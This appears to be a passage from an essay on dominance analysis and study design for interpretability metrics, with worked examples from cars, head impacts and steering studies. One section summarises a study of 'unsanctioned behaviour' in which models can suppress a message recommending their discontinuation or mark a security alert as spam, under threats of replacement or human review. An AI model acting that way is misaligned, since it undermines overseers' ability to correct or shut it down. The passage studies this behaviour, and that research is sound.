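Complete dominance fails sooner, with just two versions of A. The comparison between one version and B then includes a subset that already contains the other version. The first version adds nothing to that subset and B adds 0.028, so A no longer completely dominates B.

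Exact copies are rare, but near copies are common in interpretability research. Tan and colleagues' 28 shape measures are an example, and anyone could add more. If a theory has ten published metrics and its rival has one, each of the ten can look weak simply because ten metrics share the credit.

The obvious fix is to group similar metrics so that they enter and leave the regression together. If all versions of A form one group, the group gets 0.219 and B gets 0.059 no matter how many versions there are. The R package dominanceanalysis supports this. *Propensity Inference* (2026) likewise splits explained variance between strategic and non-strategic factors in language models' behaviour.

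The result then depends on how the predictors are grouped. In the car example, transmission's value is 0.177 when all three predictors are separate. If cylinders and layout form a single "engine" group, the value rises to 0.197, because transmission can no longer enter between the other two.

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Factors of Kinematics in Traumatic Brain Injury from Head Impacts*, predicted brain strain from 84 measures of head rotation. They grouped the same measures in three ways: by type of motion (velocity, acceleration or jerk), by direction, and by the power to which each measurement was raised. They found that acceleration was the most predictive type of motion in most datasets, but velocity was the most predictive in mixed martial arts and stock-car racing. Each grouping corresponds to a physical question, and the groups within it have equal numbers of measures,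 so none has an advantage from size.

The nearest equivalent in interpretability is to group metrics by how researchers compute them. In the steering study, neighbour density and maximum cosine come from the same list of similarities, so there is a reason to group them that doesn't depend on the results. Grouping by observed correlations is less reliable because the groups then depend on the sample and the chosen cut-off. Trying several groupings and reporting the most favourable gives a researcher the same freedom as choosing which metrics to include.

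### Computing cost and relative weights

The number of regressions doubles with each extra metric. Ten metrics need 1,023 regressions and twenty need about a million. The 28 shape measures would need 268 million, or about seven and a half hours at 10,000 regressions a second. At the same speed, 40 metrics would take three and a half years. Some software can handle far fewer metrics. Grömping warned in 2015 that the R package hier.part was reliable only with up to nine predictors.

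Johnson's relative weights, published in 2000, are a popular shortcut. The method replaces the metrics with the closest possible set of uncorrelated variables, one for each metric. Because these variables don't overlap, each one's share of R² is its squared correlation with the outcome. The method then divides each share among the original metrics in proportion to their squared correlations with that variable.

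In the running example, the uncorrelated counterpart of A has a squared correlation of 0.272 with steering success, and B's counterpart has 0.006. Each metric shares 80% of its variance with its own counterpart and 20% with the other. A's relative weight is therefore 0.8 × 0.272 + 0.2 × 0.006 = 0.219, equal to its general dominance value. Relative weights and general dominance values always agree exactly with two metrics and are usually close with more. In the simulations in *A Monte Carlo comparison of relative importance methodologies* (LeBreton, Ployhart and Ladd, 2004), relative weights matched the rankings from dominance analysis better than any other measure did, and standardised coefficients and plain correlations matched them least.

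Thomas and colleagues argued in 2014 that researchers should stop using relative weights because their derivation is conceptually flawed, even though the results agree closely with dominance analysis. Grömping thinks this goes too far because it assumes that Johnson made a naive mistake, but she still prefers the exact calculation wherever it is feasible. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation*, set the original derivation aside and ask when relative weights work.

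Relative weights make metrics look too similar when one common component dominates their correlations. If three metrics all correlate 0.9 with each other, relative weights keep 39% of the differences between the uncorrelated variables' contributions, while a benchmark that uses dominance analysis to pass the credit back to the metrics keeps 53%. For example, if one of the uncorrelated variables accounts for 60% of R², the corresponding metric gets about 44% under relative weights and 47% under the benchmark. Both methods rank the metrics in the same order when all the correlations are equal, but their rankings can differ when the correlations are unequal.

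Metrics computed from the same activations often share one large component, and relative weights are a weak shortcut in that setting. Chang and Chen's corrected version of another shortcut often does better there. But most regressions in interpretability papers have between two and ten metrics, which is few enough to run dominance analysis exactly instead of approximating it.

### Uncertainty

General dominance values are estimates, and many papers report them without any measure of uncertainty. The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which repeats the whole analysis on a thousand or more samples of rows drawn from the table with replacement. The spread of the results gives an interval for each value, and the share of resamples in which A dominates B shows how stable the ranking is.

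Grömping found in simulations that such intervals can be too narrow, with error rates up to about twice the nominal level, so a 95% interval might miss the true value up to about 10% of the time. The resampling must also account for any grouping in the data. If the rows are models from a few families, drawing individual models treats related models as independent evidence.

With two metrics, the one with the larger squared correlation dominates, so dominance is exactly as uncertain as the ranking by squared correlation. In the running example, B would come out ahead of A in about 4% of samples of 30 cases, and almost never in samples of 100. The 73 features in the steering study were too few to rank density and maximum cosine by correlation, so they are also too few to show which one dominates.

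An interval entirely above zero doesn't show that a metric contributes anything, because even a column of random numbers raises R² a little in any finite sample. With 30 cases, a random column added to a regression with metric A would get a general value of about 0.03 on average, half of what B gets in the running example. Running the analysis with a few random columns gives a rough baseline.

This problem grows with the number of predictors. Zhan and colleagues excluded two datasets because they had fewer impacts than features, but one dataset they kept has 118 impacts and 84 features. Even if the features had no relation to brain strain, the full regression would have an average R² of about 0.72, and dominance analysis would divide all of it among the features as credit.

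Using cross-validated R² instead would remove most of the inflation. But cross-validated R² can fall when a metric is added to the regression, as it did for maximum cosine in the steering study, so the values could be negative and would no longer be shares. They would still add up to the full regression's score, provided that a regression with no metrics scores zero.

### Yes-or-no and count outcomes

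Many behavioural outcomes are binary, such as whether a model refuses a request or whether a feature can steer it. Ordinary R² does not suit the logistic regressions used for such outcomes, but dominance analysis needs only a measure of fit that can be computed for every subset of predictors.

The choice of fit measure affects what the values mean. Acemoglu and colleagues set three basic conditions for the measure. It should never fall when a predictor joins the regression, which ensures that no predictor gets a negative value. It should be zero with no predictors, which makes the values add up to the total fit. It should also be one for a model that fits every case perfectly, which makes it possible to judge whether a value is large in absolute terms.

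They recommend the Kullback–Leibler R², which meets all three:

R²_KL = 1 − (deviance of the model) / (deviance with only a constant)

Deviance is twice the gap in log-likelihood between a model and one that fits every case perfectly. An R² based on deviance equals the usual R² for ordinary linear regression and McFadden's R² for yes-or-no outcomes. Other researchers had already used McFadden's R² in dominance analyses of logistic regressions. Luchman recommends the deviance-based R² for counts as well.

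The Kullback–Leibler R² and McFadden's measure differ for count data. In a model of doctor visits with nine predictors, the Kullback–Leibler R² is 0.221, of which a patient's recent days of reduced activity account for 0.125. McFadden's measure gives 0.156 and 0.088. That predictor's share is 57% under both measures, but McFadden's measure makes the model look worse than it is because it cannot reach one for these data.

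A predictor can also get a large share of the credit in a model that explains hardly anything. Among drivers who had made at least one insurance claim, the type of car was 1.54 times as important as the driver's job for predicting the number of claims. But all 13 predictors together explained only 3.4% of the deviance, so neither mattered much.

*A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) includes an even more extreme case. Harry, Hidalgo and colleagues asked 458 students who wore activity-tracking rings what concerned them most, and tested whether the answers, typically three words long, were related to sleep and exercise. The paper reports a dominance share of 36.2% for one predictor, but the total R² is only 0.0014, so that predictor accounts for about 0.05% of the variance. Dominance percentages should always be reported with the total R².

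### Possible uses in interpretability research

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study that applies dominance analysis to interpretability metrics as predictors of behaviour. Papers that compare such predictors still tend to rank them by their coefficients. *DEPART* (2026), a careful example, examines why language models do better in some languages than in others. Of its six standardised predictors of accuracy, only the similarity between a model's representations of a language and of English has a clearly positive coefficient for both language understanding (+0.065) and reasoning (+0.094).

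Four of the other predictors have intervals that include zero: the number of pieces into which the tokeniser splits words, and three measures of how languages differ in syntax, sound and geography. The paper warns against concluding that they carry no signal, since they overlap with the language's script and family, which are also in the regression. Dominance analysis would measure this overlap by comparing how much each predictor explains before and after script and family are added. It could not show whether syntactic distance itself makes a language harder for a model.

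For any table of metrics, dominance shares alone cannot show what would happen if a metric were changed. The four causal diagrams in the previous section all produce the running example's correlations, so A's value is 0.219 and B's is 0.059 under each of them. Yet the effect of raising B ranges from −0.28 to +0.30 across the diagrams. Grömping adds that an intervention can change the correlations between predictors as well as the predictor it targets, so the old shares may not describe the new situation. She still considers predictors with large shares natural candidates for intervention when no agreed theory is available. This is weak guidance for interpretability metrics, because researchers can often intervene on the model directly and measure the effect.

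### Choosing which metrics to keep

Computing all the metrics once, ranking them by general value and keeping the top few can pick the wrong set. In the car example, cylinders and layout have the highest values and together give an R² of 0.728, while cylinders and transmission give 0.759. Layout ranks above transmission because it predicts well alone, but most of what it predicts is already available from the number of cylinders.

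Copies of a metric make the problem worse. With two versions of A and one of B, each version of A has a value of 0.115 and B has 0.049. Keeping the top two means keeping A twice, which gives an R² of 0.250, while A and B together would give 0.278. Grömping states that importance, as she treats it, concerns a given set of variables in a given model and is separate from variable selection. The regressions in step 1 of a dominance analysis already include the best pair, so someone choosing metrics can find it by comparing the pairs' R², preferably cross-validated.

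### Reporting the subsets

Budescu's case for dominance analysis is that a reasonable measure of importance should reflect both what a predictor does alone and what it adds to others. General dominance values do that without arbitrarily picking one order for entering the predictors. The method's defenders don't claim that it finds a predictor's true importance. Nathans, Oswald and Nimon, in *Interpreting Multiple Regression Results*, cite Budescu's own view that there can be no "precise universal definition of importance", and argue that the term means nothing until a researcher names a specific measure.

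But averaging hides the differences between the columns of the dominance table, and most decisions depend on either the first column or the last. Few people need the general value, which is what a metric would add on average if someone picked the number of other metrics at random and then picked the metrics themselves at random.

Grömping prefers not to report the detailed dominance patterns because she finds them complex and confusing, and thinks the effort is better spent on improving the model than on analysing a crude one more closely. Her argument is persuasive for ten metrics, which require 1,023 regressions. But three metrics require only seven, and the table for the cars clearly shows that layout and cylinders overlap while transmission makes a separate contribution.

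The coefficients belong in the same table, since they are the only part of the output that reveals a flip. For the running example it would have three rows:

| Metrics in the regression | R² | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 | +0.50 | |
| B | 0.090 | | +0.30 |
| A and B | 0.278 | +0.72 | −0.28 |

For larger sets of metrics, the R package relaimpo prints each predictor's average coefficient at each model size along with the LMG shares. In the car data, the coefficient for engine layout falls from 7.9 miles per gallon when it is the only predictor to 3.0 with one other and 1.3 with both others, but stays positive. In the same output, metric B's coefficient would change sign, from +0.30 when it is the only predictor to −0.28 with a second.

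Researchers can often produce such a table for published work without the original data. The dominanceanalysis package accepts a correlation matrix, and for linear regression the correlations determine every R² and every standardised coefficient. If a paper prints the correlations among its metrics and with the outcome, readers can check any ranking it reports. Khan and colleagues would need to add only the correlations among their three metrics.

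## Can a study be designed so that the predictors do not overlap?

Researchers who can set the predictors themselves can avoid most of the overlap that dominance analysis would otherwise have to divide up. They can do so by choosing each predictor's value independently and at random. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, used this method for features of the situations in which language models act.

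### Twelve factors set at random

The outcome is unsanctioned behaviour, meaning that a model acts on its own in a way that violates norms or human intentions. In one test environment, a model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it filters email and can mark a security alert as spam.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 such environments and varied 12 factors in them. They call six of the factors strategic because they change the incentives for misbehaving. Examples are a conflict between the model's goals and human goals, a threat to replace the model, and human review of its actions. The six non-strategic factors include instructions to avoid misaligned actions, the date of the scenario and the amount of irrelevant content.

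For each run, they drew the value of every factor independently. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models and fitted Bayesian logistic regressions of the form

log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

where b is an intercept and each c is the contribution of one factor's value. When a regression pools models or environments, each combination has its own intercept.

Because the draws are independent, runs with a goal conflict are no more likely than other runs to involve human review, so the factors are nearly uncorrelated and the regression can separate their effects. Random assignment also rules out common causes of the conflict and the outcome, since only the draw determines whether a run contains a conflict. Runs with and without a conflict are alike on average in everything else, measured or not, so the coefficient estimates the effect of adding one. Uncorrelated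 predictors would not be enough for this, because a metric can be uncorrelated with every other metric in a table and still share an unmeasured cause with the outcome.

The coefficient measures the effect of particular text in particular environments. Goal conflicts often took up several paragraphs, whereas the signs that an action would or would not work tended to be subtler. The small effect of these signs may therefore reflect weak wording, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on recent Claude models in an environment where a user asks for an email opposing a hardware purchase. When there was a conflict, they often asked for clarification instead of sending the email, which counted as unsanctioned. Random assignment shows that the conflict text caused this, but not that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

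### When the measures of importance agree

When predictors are uncorrelated, each one's standardised coefficient equals its zero-order correlation with the outcome, and the squared correlations add up to R². Adding a predictor therefore raises R² by its squared correlation, whichever predictors are already in the regression. Its squared standardised coefficient, unique contribution and general dominance value all equal that squared correlation.

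How much of the outcome a predictor explains still depends on how much the predictor varies, and in an experiment the researchers decide that. Unsanctioned behaviour was rare, so Järviniemi and colleagues did more runs under the conditions they expected to produce it. They gave the model a goal in 89% of runs. A yes-or-no factor that is present in a share p of runs has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.098 at 89% and 0.25 at 50%. If they had given the model a goal in half the runs, the same effect would have explained about two and a half times as much of the outcome. The coefficient would have stayed the same, so it is better for comparing effects between experiments.

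### Strategic and non-strategic shares

Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups of factors by log-likelihood, which measures how probable a fitted regression makes the observed behaviour. Let A′ be the gain in log-likelihood from adding the strategic factors to a regression with only intercepts, B′ the gain from adding the non-strategic factors, and C′ the gain from adding both. (These letters have nothing to do with metrics A and B.) The strategic share is

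(A′ − B′ + C′) / (2C′)

This is the Shapley formula for two predictors, applied to groups of factors and divided by the total gain. Suppose the gain is 60 with the strategic factors alone, 50 with the other group alone, and 100 with both. The strategic factors then add 60 when they enter first and 50 when they enter second. The average is 55, so their share is 0.55.

In that example, the groups overlap by 10 units. With independent factors and a large sample, the joint gain should be at least the sum of the separate gains, so separate gains of 60 and 50 would give a joint gain of 110 or slightly more. The share would then be close to 60/110, and there would be almost no overlap for the Shapley average to divide.

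Strategic factors contributed slightly over half, with most models between 30% and 70%. That range covers 17 models, because the data on the other six were inconclusive. There was no clear trend with capability.

Strategic factors account for roughly half of what the factors explain. UK AISI's summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, overstates this result by attributing roughly half of all changes in behaviour to them. For a few combinations of model and environment, Järviniemi and colleagues estimated how much of the behaviour was predictable at all. On average, a regression with extra, environment-specific factors captured about half of the predictable part, and the 12 factors alone often captured much less. The summary rightly calls the split somewhat arbitrary, since a different list of factors could have produced a different split.

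Several choices in the study could also move the split:

- The non-strategic factors have more possible values, which gives them 28 free parameters against 13 for the strategic ones. Järviniemi and colleagues did not correct for this, and expect that a correction would raise the strategic share slightly.
- Some environments could not accommodate every factor. Across the six base scenarios there are seven gaps, and six of them are strategic factors.
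- The regression assumes that factors do not change each other's effects. An exploratory test of a few interactions found nothing significant.
- Four environments are ambiguous about whether the behaviour was really against human intentions. Without them, the share shifts substantially towards non-strategic factors for the more capable half of the models.

Järviniemi and colleagues had also modified the environments until models misbehaved in them, and some models said they suspected a test. For both reasons, the effects might not be similar in ordinary use.

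### Choosing cases where the metrics differ

Researchers can change one feature of a prompt while keeping the others fixed, for example by adding a goal conflict without changing the date. They can't set a finished model's probe accuracy and effective rank to chosen values in the same way, because both follow from the same weights, but they can choose which cases to study.

Suppose metrics A and B are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.80 across a dictionary of 16,000 SAE features. About 100 features would be at least half a standard deviation above average on A and at least half a standard deviation below average on B. Only about one would be at least a full standard deviation above average on A and a full standard deviation below on B. Sampling equal numbers of features from the four combinations of above and below average would reduce the correlation to 0.63, so to remove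 the overlap, a study would have to favour features that score high on one metric and low on the other much more strongly.

Selecting features by their metrics does not bias a correctly specified regression, whereas selecting them by how well they steer would. However, some features selected by their metrics will stand out only because of measurement error in one metric, and will look more ordinary when researchers recompute the metrics on fresh prompts. The zero-order correlations in the selected sample also no longer describe the whole dictionary. A study of a few dozen models, rather than thousands of features, may have no suitable cases to select.

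Researchers can also construct cases that separate the predictors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying the same analysis to a copy of the network with random weights. If a metric is equally high in the random copy, it does not reflect anything the network learned. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.76 between a signal-to-noise ratio and steerability across six real models and 38 datasets. It also uses synthetic data in which the true direction of a feature is known. In that data, the ratio has a correlation of 0.91 with how well the estimated direction matches the true one, but only −0.33 with sparsity. This suggests that the ratio predicts steerability because it reflects how well the direction was recovered, provided that real activations resemble the synthetic ones.

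### Easy zeros in a study of steering

The choice of cases can also make a single metric look better than it is. Billa, for example, computed a metric by applying a model's output matrix to its intermediate activations. Across 24 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, the metric's peak value had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the strongest steering effect. But for half of those concepts the metric never exceeded 0.1, and steering them raised the target word's probability by at most 0.024. A metric that put all 24 concepts in the correct half but ranked them at random within each half would average a correlation of 0.75.

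Billa checked for this by recalculating the correlation without the low-scoring concepts. The number of concepts is in brackets.

| Model | All controlled concepts | Only those with a metric above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

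Billa describes the restricted correlation as moderate on smaller models and strong on larger ones, yet the smallest model here has the highest value. Chance could explain much of the variation, since the 95% interval for Gemma's 0.52 runs from about −0.1 to 0.85.

The calculation should include the zeros when someone is deciding whether to try steering a concept at all, because the metric is meant to identify them. The right-hand column is relevant to someone choosing among concepts that can be steered.

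The zeros also complicate Billa's account of an earlier null result, a correlation of only 0.18 across a more varied set of five concept families. Billa attributes this result to differences in task structure, such as the number of possible answers, and removed those differences by giving every new concept two answers and matched templates. Controlling for them by design is sensible, but in Gemma-2-2B the metric peaks at 0.28 or higher in all five original families, so they contained no easy zeros. Adding such cases may account for part of the rise from 0.18 to 0.86.

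A separate analysis compares layers, using 26 layers for each of the five original families. The metric and the steering effect both increase with depth, so Billa controlled for layer number, which left a partial correlation of 0.51 across the 130 points. The metric is zero in the first 16 layers of every family, so 80 of the points are zeros. A straight-line control for depth cannot remove a pattern that stays flat for 16 layers and then rises sharply. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, so the very small p-value, which is calculated as if all 130 points were independent, overstates the evidence.

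### Changing the measured property

Researchers can deliberately change a metric during training. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) studied class selectivity, which measures how differently a neuron responds to different classes of image. They added a term to the training objective that pushed selectivity up or down. In one network, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and in another, reducing it raised accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every model and dataset they tested.

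This experiment gives much stronger evidence than a correlation between selectivity and accuracy across existing networks. But the added term may have changed other properties of the networks too, so strictly the experiment measures the effect of the term rather than of selectivity alone. Changing selectivity by several unrelated methods would help, because they are unlikely to share the same side effects. The drawback is that every data point requires a training run.

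Intervening on activations takes fewer resources. *Pretty Linear Liars* compares its probes with Distributed Alignment Search, which chooses a direction by how well interventions along it work. Such a direction needs testing on new inputs, because it may work only on the inputs used to find it. Strong interventions can also push activations outside their normal range. When Billa made the steering strong enough, the model's output degenerated into repetition.

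Some metrics do not correspond to anything in the model that a researcher could intervene on. Neighbour density, from the steering study by Khan and colleagues, measures how crowded an SAE's dictionary is around a feature. Retraining the SAE with a larger dictionary could change the density without changing the language model.

### Unseen model families

A regression that relies on a pattern of overlap found in only one family of models is likely to predict badly in another. Researchers can check for this by withholding one family and testing on it. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) did so with 660 cases from GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 models, using metrics to classify each case as above or below a cut-off. For each withheld family, it chose the best of 15 pairs of metrics using only the other two families. The chosen pairs had an average AUC of 0.935 on the withheld families, compared with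 0.908 for one metric used alone.

Choosing the metrics without the test family is the right procedure, because otherwise that family influences the choice. But three families are too few to establish that a gap of 0.027 would persist. The paper calls the exercise a sensitivity analysis because its earlier analyses had already used all three families. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) withholds five families in turn, one with nearly 60 models and the others with about 20 each, but each family is still only one test of whether the predictions transfer.

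Good predictions on a new model family don't show what causes the behaviour. They also can't distinguish two metrics that overlap as much in the new family as in the old ones. Different families are not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors if they share a developer or a base architecture, or if they are individually accurate.

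### Thirty checkpoints from three base models

Suppose a study has 30 checkpoints, ten from each of three base models. Checkpoints from the same base model share an architecture, a tokeniser and most of their training data, so they are not 30 independent cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

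Here n is the number of cases, m is the number per group, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if cases in the same group are no more alike than cases in different groups and 1 if they are identical. With ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 8.2, and the 30 checkpoints are equivalent to about 3.7 independent ones. With 100 checkpoints per base model, they would still be equivalent to only about 3.7, so adding base models helps far more than adding checkpoints.

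That formula applies to an average. For a regression coefficient, ρ is replaced by the product of two intraclass correlations, one for the metric (given the other metrics) and one for the regression's errors. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the design effect is about 7.5. In the running example, B's coefficient of −0.28 had a standard error of 0.27 with 30 independent cases, and here the standard error would be about 0.74. If the metric varies as much within base models as between them, the design effect is close to 1 and the coefficient is estimated more precisely, but it still describes only those three base models.

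The correction can be large. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The intraclass correlation is about 0.90, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. When the paper treats each rule as one observation, none of the four closest comparisons between top models is statistically significant.

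With very few groups, even a perfectly consistent result can't be statistically significant. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026), a study of speech synthesis, found an effect in the same direction in all six of its checkpoints. If the six were independent, the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 2/2⁶, or 0.031. But they come from three families, and with three independent cases the minimum is 2/2³, or 0.25. The paper therefore bases its standard error on the three families instead of the 982 generated recordings.

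Cases can also become dependent on each other during an experiment. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had copies of a model talk in groups of eight for 30 rounds. The conversations shifted the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire, so each group counts as one case in the analysis.

*The Geometric Canary* (2026) handles repeated measurements well. Its 1,035 observations come from 69 models with 15 random seeds each, so it averages over the seeds and reports correlations across the 69 models. It still counts any models from the same family as separate cases. It also computes the metrics and the steering results on separate data, so unusual examples cannot distort both. Two versions of its stability metric correlate with steering at 0.89 and 0.77. After controlling for two other measures of how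 well the classes separate, the correlations fall to 0.67 and 0.05, so the second version adds almost nothing to those measures.

The propensity study has the same limitation despite its size. Its 628,653 runs allow precise estimates of effects within an environment, but the 11 environments come from six base scenarios and the 23 models from four developers. Järviniemi and colleagues gave less weight to environments that share a scenario. They note that a more principled regression would treat each environment's effects as a sample from a wider distribution, but this would need many more environments than they could build. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the team, proposes measuring progress by how accurately researchers can predict behaviour in environments held back from the analysis.
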